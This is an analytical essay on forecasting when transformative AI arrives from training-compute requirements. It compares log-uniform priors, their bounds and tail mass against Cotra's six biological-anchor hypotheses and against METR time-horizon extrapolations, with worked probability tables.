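Most of the forecasts so far use an upper bound of 10^41 FLOP and a lower bound of 10^21 or 10^24. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a pessimist complaining that a range of 17 orders of magnitude "barely constrains our expectations at all". Others criticize the bounds more sharply, saying that they are arbitrary and yet determine the answer.

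We can test this by moving one bound at a time and recalculating the chance that three more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough. Suppose that training runs of up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP (10^26.7), about the size of Grok 4's, have failed to produce transformative AI. Three more orders of magnitude would bring runs to 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

### Moving the ceiling

With no tail mass, the chance is three divided by the number of orders of magnitude between 10^26.7 and the ceiling.

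| Ceiling | Orders of magnitude remaining | Chance that the next three suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 4.3 | 70% |
| 10^36 FLOP | 9.3 | 32% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 14.3 | 21% |
| 10^50 FLOP | 23.3 | 13% |

The criticism is correct about the upper bound. The highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, solely because of differing opinions about amounts of compute that nobody has tried.

Small errors in a high ceiling change the forecast little. If the ceiling is Cotra's estimate of evolution compute, making it ten times larger or smaller moves the forecast from 21 percent to about 20 or 23 percent. Raising a ceiling of 10^31 by the same factor lowers the forecast from 70 to 57 percent. A forecaster who uses a low ceiling therefore needs a much better argument for its exact value.

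The ceilings that people have argued for cover a narrower range than those in the table. The Direct Approach's 5 × 10^34 FLOP gives a probability of about 38 percent, and Kokotajlo's 3 × 10^35 gives 34 percent. Erdil's largest correction for evolutionary luck raises the ceiling to 10^47 and gives 15 percent. Choosing among these ceilings can still change the probability by a factor of two and a half.

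The choice of ceiling will matter more if larger training runs also fail to produce transformative AI. If all runs up to 10^33 FLOP fail, a ceiling of 10^36 would make success within the next three orders of magnitude certain, while a ceiling of 10^50 would give it an 18 percent chance.

### Moving the floor

If the prior has no tail mass, the lower bound stops affecting the forecast once training runs have passed it, so two people who started with the same upper bound but lower bounds of 10^15 and 10^24 FLOP now have identical distributions.

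Tail mass prevents an exact cancellation. The next table sets aside 20 percent of the initial probability for requirements above 10^41.

| Floor | Probability above 10^41 after the failures | Chance that the next three orders of magnitude suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 31% | 14% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 26% | 16% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 23% | 16% |

Someone whose prior starts at 10^15 operations has seen more of the range fail, so they become more inclined to think nothing in the range will work. The effect is small, since even a floor of one operation gives 12 percent, and a floor just below the largest failed run gives 17 percent.

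The dispute over how fast the brain computes hardly affects a log-uniform forecast made today. Carlsmith's plausible range for that rate implies lifetime compute of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. If the tail mass stays the same, moving the prior's lower bound across that range changes the forecast by less than one percentage point.

The upper bound has much more influence than the lower bound because developers approach the range from below. Each larger training run tests the low end, and its result replaces the forecaster's assumption there. Nobody has tested anything near the high end, so the forecast still depends on the original assumption there.

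A floor above the largest run can leave little or no probability on the next three orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the brain implies a lifetime compute of 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP. With a floor of 10^29, a ceiling of 10^41 and no tail mass, the chance for those three orders of magnitude would be only 6 percent. With a floor of 10^30, it would be zero.

The starting point also matters more in Davidson's main framework, where each failed trial lowers the chance that the next one succeeds. When he measures effort in researchers' working time, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises his high-end probability of AGI by 2036 from 15 to 25 percent.

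### Changing the tail mass

The table below varies the ceiling and the tail mass together, with the floor at 10^21 FLOP.

| Ceiling | No tail mass | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 70% | 55% | 44% | 21% |
| 10^36 FLOP | 32% | 27% | 23% | 12% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 21% | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| 10^50 FLOP | 13% | 11% | 10% | 6% |

Raising the probability placed above the ceiling from zero to 20 percent lowers the estimated chance of transformative AI far more with a low ceiling than with a high one. Training runs without transformative AI already cover more than half of the range up to 10^31 FLOP on a log scale, so a forecaster with that ceiling now has much more reason to doubt it.

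Tail mass acts like extra orders of magnitude above the ceiling. For a range from 10^21 to 10^41, a 20 percent tail has the same effect as raising the ceiling to 10^46, and a 50 percent tail has the same effect as raising it to 10^61.

Two forecasters can therefore disagree about the ceiling and still make the same forecast. A ceiling of 10^41 with a 20 percent tail and a ceiling of 10^31 with a 60 percent tail both give 4 percent to each order of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^31, so the forecasts agree up to 10^31. The forecast for the next few orders of magnitude depends on their share of all the probability above the largest failed run, however the rest is distributed.

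### Whether biology can set the bounds

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that we can't use biological figures to estimate how much compute AI needs. The piece is an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by then. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

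Yudkowsky says the date depends on three things: the hardware available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first. His figure for the brain described how one product of evolution uses computation, but nobody knew how the first human-level AI would use it. Yudkowsky writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that these two kinds of ignorance don't combine into knowledge.

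Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is useless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing their computation looks better only because we know less about how each uses computation.

Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and calculates when ships will be as big as the moon. With a suitable growth rate for ships and an inaccurate figure for the moon's size, the answer is 2052.

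Yudkowsky rejects estimates of evolution's computation for the same reason. He considers the total, 10^43 operations in his example, irrelevant because people who invent a learning algorithm and then run it use computation very differently from natural selection.

The objection matters mainly for the ceiling of a log-uniform prior. Training runs have passed the floor, so a forecaster can accept that brains provide no evidence about the minimum compute needed and still make nearly the same forecast.

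In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defends using the evolutionary figure mainly as an upper bound. He thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, they should need no more of it than evolution did, even if the two processes are very different.

Karnofsky would not treat watts the same way. He would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if it had begun to match insects at about an insect's power consumption, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation is a better measure because the main use of extra power would be to do more computation.

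Cotra also argues, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that by the time developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. An unexpected method can therefore lower the compute requirement while the upper bound still holds.

Yudkowsky answered that a compute-heavy route sets an upper bound only if it would work. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to what Cotra considered human size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something close to that architecture was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of further innovation.

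Later progress favours Karnofsky on this point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not occurred. The test is imperfect because developers have changed their training methods since GPT-3, and it provides little evidence about 10^41 FLOP.

Yudkowsky's two main criticisms are hard to combine. If Cotra's estimate is predictably too high, it is at least some kind of upper bound, but if the method she describes might never work, the estimate could be too low. In the dialogue he concedes that this complaint is partly fair and separates the two claims. He thinks the biological estimate provides very little information, and he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

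Yudkowsky does offer one way to use biology, though he calls both of its reference points bad. As researchers learn more, the compute they need should fall from the amount needed to repeat evolution towards the amount needed to run one brain. As a rough illustration, he suggests that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, reduces the compute needed by ten orders of magnitude. If a forecaster lowered the ceiling by that much, from 10^41 to 10^31, the forecast would be 70 percent. But Yudkowsky warns against using the idea to predict dates.

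Alexander takes a middle position. He cites a table by the researcher Paul Christiano that compares natural and artificial systems, in which the natural ones usually do better by a few orders of magnitude. The gaps vary across five orders of magnitude, and Alexander notes that they change as technology improves. He still gives the comparison some weight, and says his update from Cotra's report was not "literally zero". Christiano's table covers finished systems, so it supports a comparison with one brain better than one with evolution's search.

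Alexander also gives weight to Shulman's view that researchers tend to find suitable algorithms once they have enough compute to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy points out that this could justify biological figures as upper bounds. AI will need the same compute to match biology if biology uses the best algorithm, and less if it uses a worse one. But Kosoy doubts that performance would vary smoothly with compute across very different algorithms.

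Chess gives some reason for that doubt. Christiano calculates that with modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner did. But he notes that the old algorithms basically can't reach modern strength with more compute. If the algorithms of a given year have similar limits in AI research, no amount of compute would be enough without new ideas. A forecaster who holds the algorithms fixed should therefore keep some tail mass, even if they accept that AI developers can search more efficiently than evolution.

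Yudkowsky's objection is convincing against using evolution compute as a best guess. Evolution compute can still serve as an upper bound, but nobody can say to within several orders of magnitude where that bound should be. If the bound could be anywhere from 10^36 to 10^46, the forecast ranges from 32 percent at the lowest bound to 16 percent at the highest.

### Why a wider range is not more cautious

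Responding to this doubt by raising the upper bound until nobody could object to it can make a forecast more confident. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who notes that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and therefore expects to wait about 50,000 more. The resulting distribution is very wide, yet it gives a roughly 99 percent probability that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

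A forecaster using a log-uniform prior with a ceiling of 10^100 FLOP and no tail mass would be 96 percent sure that the next three orders of magnitude of compute won't be enough for transformative AI. That is a strong prediction about training runs in the near future, and it comes entirely from setting a high ceiling to be careful about the distant end of the range.

Putting some probability in a tail above the range is a better way to allow for extreme compute requirements than stretching the range to include them. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply describes Cotra's 10 percent tail as covering the possibility that even 10^70 FLOP would not be enough with the ideas of 2020. If a forecaster stretches the range to run from 10^21 to 10^70 FLOP, the chance that the next three orders of magnitude suffice is 7 percent. Keeping the ceiling at 10^41 and setting aside 10 percent above it gives 18 percent.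 The stretched range gives a lower forecast because it puts 59 percent of the initial probability above 10^41, probably far more than the forecaster intended.

### A distribution over ceilings

A forecaster who is uncertain about the ceiling can give it its own probability distribution. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research suggested a similar change to Cotra's model in a comment that Alexander quotes. He says the model is probably overconfident because it uses single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, where it should use distributions.

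Suppose a forecaster thinks ceilings of 10^31, 10^41 and 10^50 FLOP are equally likely, with a floor of 10^21 and no tail mass. The forecaster should first update these weights on the failures so far. Under the 10^31 ceiling, there was only a 43 percent chance that runs of up to 10^26.7 FLOP would all fail. The chances under the other two were 72 and 80 percent, so those ceilings gain weight.

| Ceiling | Initial weight | Chance of the failures so far | New weight | Chance that the next three orders of magnitude suffice |
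|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 33% | 43% | 22% | 70% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 33% | 72% | 37% | 21% |
| 10^50 FLOP | 33% | 80% | 41% | 13% |

The second step is to average the three forecasts using the new weights, which gives 28 percent, compared with 35 percent without the update. Davidson reweights his own models in the same way, reducing the weight of those that assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020.

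The mixture also makes the forecaster's response to further failures more reasonable. The chance that the next tenfold increase in compute will be enough rises from about 9 percent at 10^26.7 FLOP to 14 percent at 10^30. If 10^31 FLOP is also not enough, the forecaster rules out the lowest ceiling and the chance falls to 7 percent. A single ceiling of 10^31 would have made success by that point certain.

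The forecaster still has to choose the three ceilings and their initial weights. If the lowest ceiling, 10^31, gets an initial weight of 10 percent and the other two split the rest equally, the forecast is 20 percent. Raising that weight to 60 percent raises the forecast to 41 percent. The lowest ceiling has so much influence because all of its probability is spread over only 4.3 orders of magnitude.

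The floor also has a small effect on the forecast again, because it affects how well each ceiling predicted the failures. With equal initial weights, moving the floor from 10^15 to 10^24 raises the forecast from 26 to 31 percent.

### Sloping edges

A forecaster can also avoid an abrupt end at the ceiling. For example, the probability per order of magnitude could stay level up to 10^36 FLOP and then decline in a straight line to zero at 10^46. If runs of up to 10^40 FLOP had failed, the next tenfold increase would have a 31 percent chance of being enough, compared with 100 percent if the prior ended abruptly at 10^41.

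The sloping edge leaves today's forecast at exactly 21 percent, because it moves probability from below 10^41 to above it without changing the total above 10^26.7. If the decline instead begins at 10^41 and reaches zero at 10^51, the forecast drops to 16 percent. A sloping edge prevents absurd certainty near the top of the range, but the forecaster still has to decide where the slope begins and ends, which for the near term is much the same as choosing a ceiling.

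Sloping the prior at its lower bound makes no difference once training runs have passed the sloped region, unless the forecaster also puts some probability in a tail. Even then the effect is small, for the same reason that moving the lower bound has little effect.

### Reporting a range of forecasts

The simplest fix is to publish several forecasts. With no tail mass, a forecaster could report that the chance of reaching transformative AI within the next three orders of magnitude of compute is 13 percent if the ceiling is 10^50 and 32 percent if it is 10^36. This avoids false precision and shows readers that the forecast depends on the ceiling. Someone still has to decide which ceilings to include, since adding 10^31 would raise the top of the range to 70 percent.

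A range covers only the inputs the forecaster varies. Cotra gave readers tools to change her assumptions, but Alexander notes that under her model, the chance of transformative AI arriving by today's typical median forecast was still less than 10 percent. He attributes this much more to the model's estimate of algorithmic progress than to its biological figures. High and low estimates of the compute requirement roughly cancelled out in her weighted average, so using only the most plausible one would barely have changed her result.

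Before any training runs have failed to produce transformative AI, lowering the floor of a log-uniform prior by four orders of magnitude and raising its ceiling by four leaves the median compute requirement unchanged. Once failed runs have passed both the original and the lowered floor, only the change to the ceiling matters. If the prior puts no probability outside its bounds, raising the ceiling from 10^41 to 10^45 then moves the median of the remaining distribution up by two orders of magnitude.

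Growth in compute is a separate source of error. Alexander reports that John Crox checked Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The next table applies both rates to a log-uniform prior with no tail mass. It measures compute relative to today's algorithms and again starts from 10^26.7 FLOP.

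| Ceiling | Chance within three years at 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 18% | 33% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 12% | 22% |
| 10^50 FLOP | 7% | 13% |

If growth is slower, varying only the ceiling gives a range of 7 to 18 percent. Faster growth with a ceiling of 10^41 gives 22 percent, which is outside that range.

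## An even spread compared with a peaked distribution

Moving the bounds changes how much probability each order of magnitude receives, but each still receives an equal share. A forecaster who knew something about how developers might build transformative AI could reasonably favour some parts of the range over others.

A reader raised this objection in 2021, in a comment on the blog post *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Kokotajlo had argued that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. Engineers built working aircraft at about the time their engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, though they did not understand how birds soar or steer. AI might similarly arrive soon after developers can train a network the size of a brain for the length of a childhood. He considered the flight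 example weak evidence, and another reader pointed to nuclear fusion, which engineers have found much harder than flight.

At the other extreme, developers might have to search for a design as evolution did, with 17 orders of magnitude more compute. Kokotajlo suggested spreading probability evenly between the two, and the reader asked why. Someone who expects developers to repeat evolution should put that probability in a bell curve around the amount of compute evolution used, and put probability elsewhere only if some other route might work there. Ten to a hundred times the compute of one lifetime is enough for a search through only 10 to 100 brain-sized agents. The reader thought the chance that such a small search would reproduce evolution's work was much closer to zero than to 4 percent.

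Kokotajlo agreed about evolution but defended the even spread as a first approximation for all routes together. A better method would list the routes and give each its own bell curve, roughly as Cotra did. But he worried that nobody can be sure the list is complete, and a forecast from an incomplete list is hard to trust.

The reader also expected transformative AI fairly soon, because the remaining problems seemed small. The reader therefore objected mainly to the middle of the range, where compute is far above a human lifetime's but far too low to repeat evolution.

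If a prior has a gap in the middle, failed training runs can sharply lower the chance that the next few orders of magnitude of compute will suffice. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to two routes, one centred on 10^27 FLOP and the other on 10^41, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If runs up to 10^27 FLOP have failed, the chance that the next three orders of magnitude suffice is 29 percent. If runs up to 10^31 have failed, it is only 2 percent, because the lower-compute route has almost certainly failed and the other probably needs far more compute. Under a log-uniform prior up to 10^41, with no probability above that, the chance would rise from 21 to 30 percent.

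### Cotra's six hypotheses

Cotra's distribution combines six such routes, each with its own median and weight, and gives a seventh weight to the possibility that none of them works. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes roughly a child's computation, with an allowance for less efficient methods | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
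| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | The system has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes up to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes roughly evolution's computation | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
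| None of these | The requirement is higher still | None | 10% |

The horizon is how long a system has to act before it learns whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a research project might wait a year. For the three horizon hypotheses, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training compute = computation per second × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

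The number of horizons grows with the number of parameters, because larger networks need more data. At her central rate of 10^16 FLOP per second, the medium-horizon median corresponds to about 10^14 attempts of nine hours each. A horizon ten times as long would require ten times the compute.

The weights are judgements, but she gives reasons for them. She gives the lifetime hypothesis only 5 percent, partly because, if it were true, a rich company could probably have built a transformative system already and made an enormous profit. Another reason is that machine learning systems need far more examples than people do to learn a similar skill.

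Cotra doubts the genome hypothesis because one of its predictions had already failed. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size. If genome size determined the cost of training, developers in 2020 could have spent about $2.25 million to train a small system that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Several groups had tried to build systems that learn new skills this quickly, without success. Evidence can thus make a hypothesis about a particular route less likely before anyone can afford the full training run. A log-uniform prior can't be tested this way because it makes no claims about routes.

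### The two distributions side by side

Cotra presents her combined distribution as a chart. The probabilities below approximate that distribution, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude for each hypothesis.

The approximation also includes her adjustment for low requirements. She ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime hypothesis's original probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon hypothesis's. The approximation removes 32 and 7 percent, so its curves are about the right width.

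| Compute | Six hypotheses, approximate | Log-uniform, no tail | Log-uniform, 20% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 4% | 18% | 14% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 16% | 35% | 28% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 48% | 65% | 52% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Both log-uniform priors start at 10^24 FLOP. The one with tail mass gives the same probability as the six hypotheses at 10^41 and nearly the same at 10^35. They differ mainly at low requirements, and only part of that difference comes from the shape of the distributions. Applying Cotra's adjustment for low requirements to the prior with tail mass lowers its probability at 10^27 from 14 to 9 percent.

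Her distribution has a low peak. In the approximation, the probability per order of magnitude rises from about 3 percent just above 10^27 FLOP to 7 percent around 10^34, then falls to between 3 and 4 percent just below 10^41. The log-uniform prior with tail mass gives each order of magnitude in this range 4.7 percent.

If training runs up to 10^27 FLOP have failed to produce transformative AI, and we ignore improvements in algorithms since 2020, the chance that the next three orders of magnitude will be enough is about 13 percent under the six hypotheses and 16 percent under the log-uniform prior with tail mass. Using standard deviations of three or five instead of four would change the approximate probability at 10^30 by only about two percentage points.

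A moderate change in the weights makes more difference. If a forecaster doubles the short-horizon weight to 40 percent and takes the extra 20 points from the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, the probability for the next three orders of magnitude rises from 13 to 17 percent. Kokotajlo has considered a version of Cotra's distribution that places 80 percent of the probability below 10^35 FLOP but keeps its shape in that range. This version gives 21 percent, the same as the log-uniform prior without tail mass.

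The failure to reach transformative AI so far is only weak evidence for one shape over the other. The probability that 10^27 FLOP would not be enough was 96 percent under the six hypotheses and 86 percent under the log-uniform prior with tail mass. A forecaster who started with equal confidence in both would now favour the six hypotheses by only 53 to 47.

### Peaks that add up to a plateau

The distributions are so similar because wide, overlapping peaks add up to an almost flat distribution. The next table uses six equally weighted bell curves with centres three orders of magnitude apart, from 10^25.5 to 10^40.5 FLOP. The right-hand column compares the probability density per order of magnitude at a middle peak with the density halfway to the next peak.

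| Standard deviation of each peak | Density at a peak compared with the density halfway to the next |
|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 45 times as high |
| 0.75 | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 1.03 times |

Once the standard deviation is half the distance between the peaks, the middle of the distribution is level to within about 3 percent, and only the outer edges slope. Cotra's medians are one to three and a half orders of magnitude apart, and her distributions are even wider, so the peak in her combined distribution comes mostly from unequal weights and uneven spacing.

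Her husband made a similar point while defending her report in an online discussion, where he disclosed that they were married and that he might be biased. He argued that a broad spread over horizon lengths produces nearly the same range of estimates as the span from one human lifetime to evolution, which makes it easy to end up with a probability of about 5 percent per order of magnitude.

He was answering a complaint that Cotra's result depended too much on the future price of computing. Her model gave about a 34 percent chance of transformative AI within roughly a century if computers never improved. The chance rose to 52 percent if compute became about 900 times cheaper, and to 78 percent if it became another ten thousand times cheaper. Each tenfold drop in price therefore added about six percentage points in both steps, much as it would under a log-uniform prior.

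Cotra uses log-uniform distributions as inputs. She divides horizons between one second and 10^9 seconds into three bands, each three orders of magnitude wide, and spreads the probability within each band evenly over the logarithm of the horizon. (She gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the longest band, but the band's width and its median of about a year fit 12 days.) Her uncertainty about scale remains, but much of it is now about the horizon instead of the total compute.

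Theory does little to narrow the range of plausible horizons. In one of Cotra's examples, a system learns skills with horizons from one second to 32 years. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and the compute requirement differs by five orders of magnitude. Cotra was very uncertain which case was closer to the truth.

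The similarity between the two distributions only weakly supports the log-uniform prior, because almost any list of vague guesses scattered across the range would produce a plateau, even if the guesses were bad.

Wide peaks reduce the error from leaving a route off the list, which was Kokotajlo's worry. Suppose the forecaster in the table forgot the route centred on 10^31.5 FLOP and shared its weight among the other five. The density there would fall by about three-quarters if the peaks had standard deviations of 1.5, but by only a sixth if they had standard deviations of four. Cotra also interprets her hypotheses broadly, counting an unexpected method as a success for whichever hypothesis implies a similar amount of compute.

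### A central value for economic modelling

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, reduces Cotra's wide distribution to a single number with a range. The number is the training compute that would let AI perform every task. It defaults to 10^36.5 FLOP, and users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI takes these figures from Cotra's report on transformative AI, though AI could be transformative without automating every task.

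That range leaves out much of the lower part of her distribution. In the approximation above, about a third of the probability is below 10^33 FLOP, as are the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses. The higher minimum makes some sense for full automation, but users can't explore transformative AI at 10^30 FLOP with this parameter.

*GATE* measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of early 2025, while Cotra's requirements are based on those of 2020. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about once a year. Five years of such progress would reduce 10^36.5 FLOP to about 10^35, but no such correction appears in the justification for the default.

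*GATE* also uses an even spread over orders of magnitude to model partial automation. With the default settings, AI can initially do 10 percent of tasks. The share starts to rise at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5, gaining about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude. The formula for this rise is the same as the cumulative probability under a log-uniform prior, but here it describes how compute requirements vary across tasks. Even if these requirements were known exactly, the economy would change gradually as AI became able to do more tasks.

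### Forecasts from measured trends

Other recent forecasts avoid estimating a compute requirement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that updated data on computing and algorithms have moved the central estimates of compute-based models from about 2040 to about 2030. The estimates moved because the inputs grew faster, not because the requirement is better known. The review adds that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's later model of how AI could speed up AI research.

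METR's time horizon has become a popular alternative. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithm of this length over time and extend it. Cotra's horizon is a different quantity, the time until a system in training gets feedback.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the line to tasks that would take a person a working day, week, month or year. The table shows how long a system that starts with a 16-hour time horizon would take to reach the last three.

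| Task length | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |

The seven-month figure describes the period from 2019 to 2025, and the four-month figure is closer to the trend since 2024. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who plans around the faster rate and distrusts the older data because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extrapolated to many month-long tasks within three to six years.

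These forecasts have an advantage over any prior on compute because they start from what AI systems have done, don't require an estimate of the computation used by the brain or evolution, and can be contradicted by new measurements within months. Choosing the wrong growth rate from the table would change the predicted date when AI can complete year-long tasks by less than two years.

A fitted line understates the uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models 10,000 times to produce error bands, which reflect variation among the models but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. It also follows METR in excluding models with a time horizon above 16 hours from the fit, because they are too capable for the test to measure well.

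The trend in AI time horizons may depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. If all of these have grown at steady rates, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon, so a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. The model excludes the possibility of AI rapidly improving its own software without more compute.

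Forecasters using time horizons still have to decide what length of task would make AI transformative. Suppose someone is sure only that the answer is between a month and a century of human work, a range of about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings. An even spread over that range gives each doubling a probability of about 10 percent. The trend would cross the range in three and a half years at the faster rate or six at the slower one. This is also a log-uniform prior, but it covers three orders of magnitude instead of 17, so the choice of shape and bounds matters much less.

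Another approach is to measure an ability that matters for AI research. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the judgement used in choosing and designing experiments. It expresses taste as a compute multiplier. Since GPT-5.2, this multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index keeps rising by about 14 points a year, the multiplier will grow roughly eightfold a year.

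*TasteVal* applies this result to the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how quickly AI could improve after it has automated all coding. The speed of improvement in that model is very sensitive to how fast research taste rises with effective compute, and a measurement of that rate can replace a guess. A forecaster who uses the measurement has to assume that taste improves as fast in the work of leading AI companies as it does on the test. The measured rate also comes only from models released since a recent break in the trend.

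### The cost of being wrong

A forecaster who chooses a peaked distribution may be relying on a false belief. Suppose a forecaster is convinced that the requirement is close to 10^35 FLOP and uses a bell curve centered there, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. This prior is far more informative than a log-uniform one if the forecaster is right, but it treats the correct answer as practically impossible if the requirement is actually 10^30 FLOP.

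| Prior | Probability of a requirement from 10^34 to 10^36 FLOP | Probability from 10^29 to 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak at 10^35 | 68% | 0.003% |
| Log-uniform from 10^24 to 10^41 | 12% | 12% |
| Equal weight on both | 40% | 6% |

The log-uniform prior has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out evidence that may be sound. In 2020, Cotra didn't know whether systems trained mostly on quick feedback could learn to do long tasks. Since then, language models that learned largely by predicting the next word have progressed to tasks that take people hours. Some of them were also trained with reinforcement learning on longer problems, so this doesn't settle the question, but it supports giving more weight to the short-horizon hypothesis. A forecaster with a log-uniform prior has no hypothesis about horizons to update, and can only rule out amounts of compute that have proved insufficient.

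Giving equal weight to both priors limits the possible loss, because the combined prior assigns every part of the range at least half the probability that the log-uniform prior would. It also keeps some probability for routes nobody has thought of, including ones that need less compute than the known routes.

Combining the log-uniform prior with a peak at 10^35 FLOP still roughly halves the near-term forecast. If runs up to 10^27 FLOP have failed to produce transformative AI, the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough is about 10 percent, compared with 21 percent under the log-uniform prior alone. Nearly all of that 10 percent comes from the log-uniform half, so anyone who adds the peak needs evidence good enough to justify the lower forecast.
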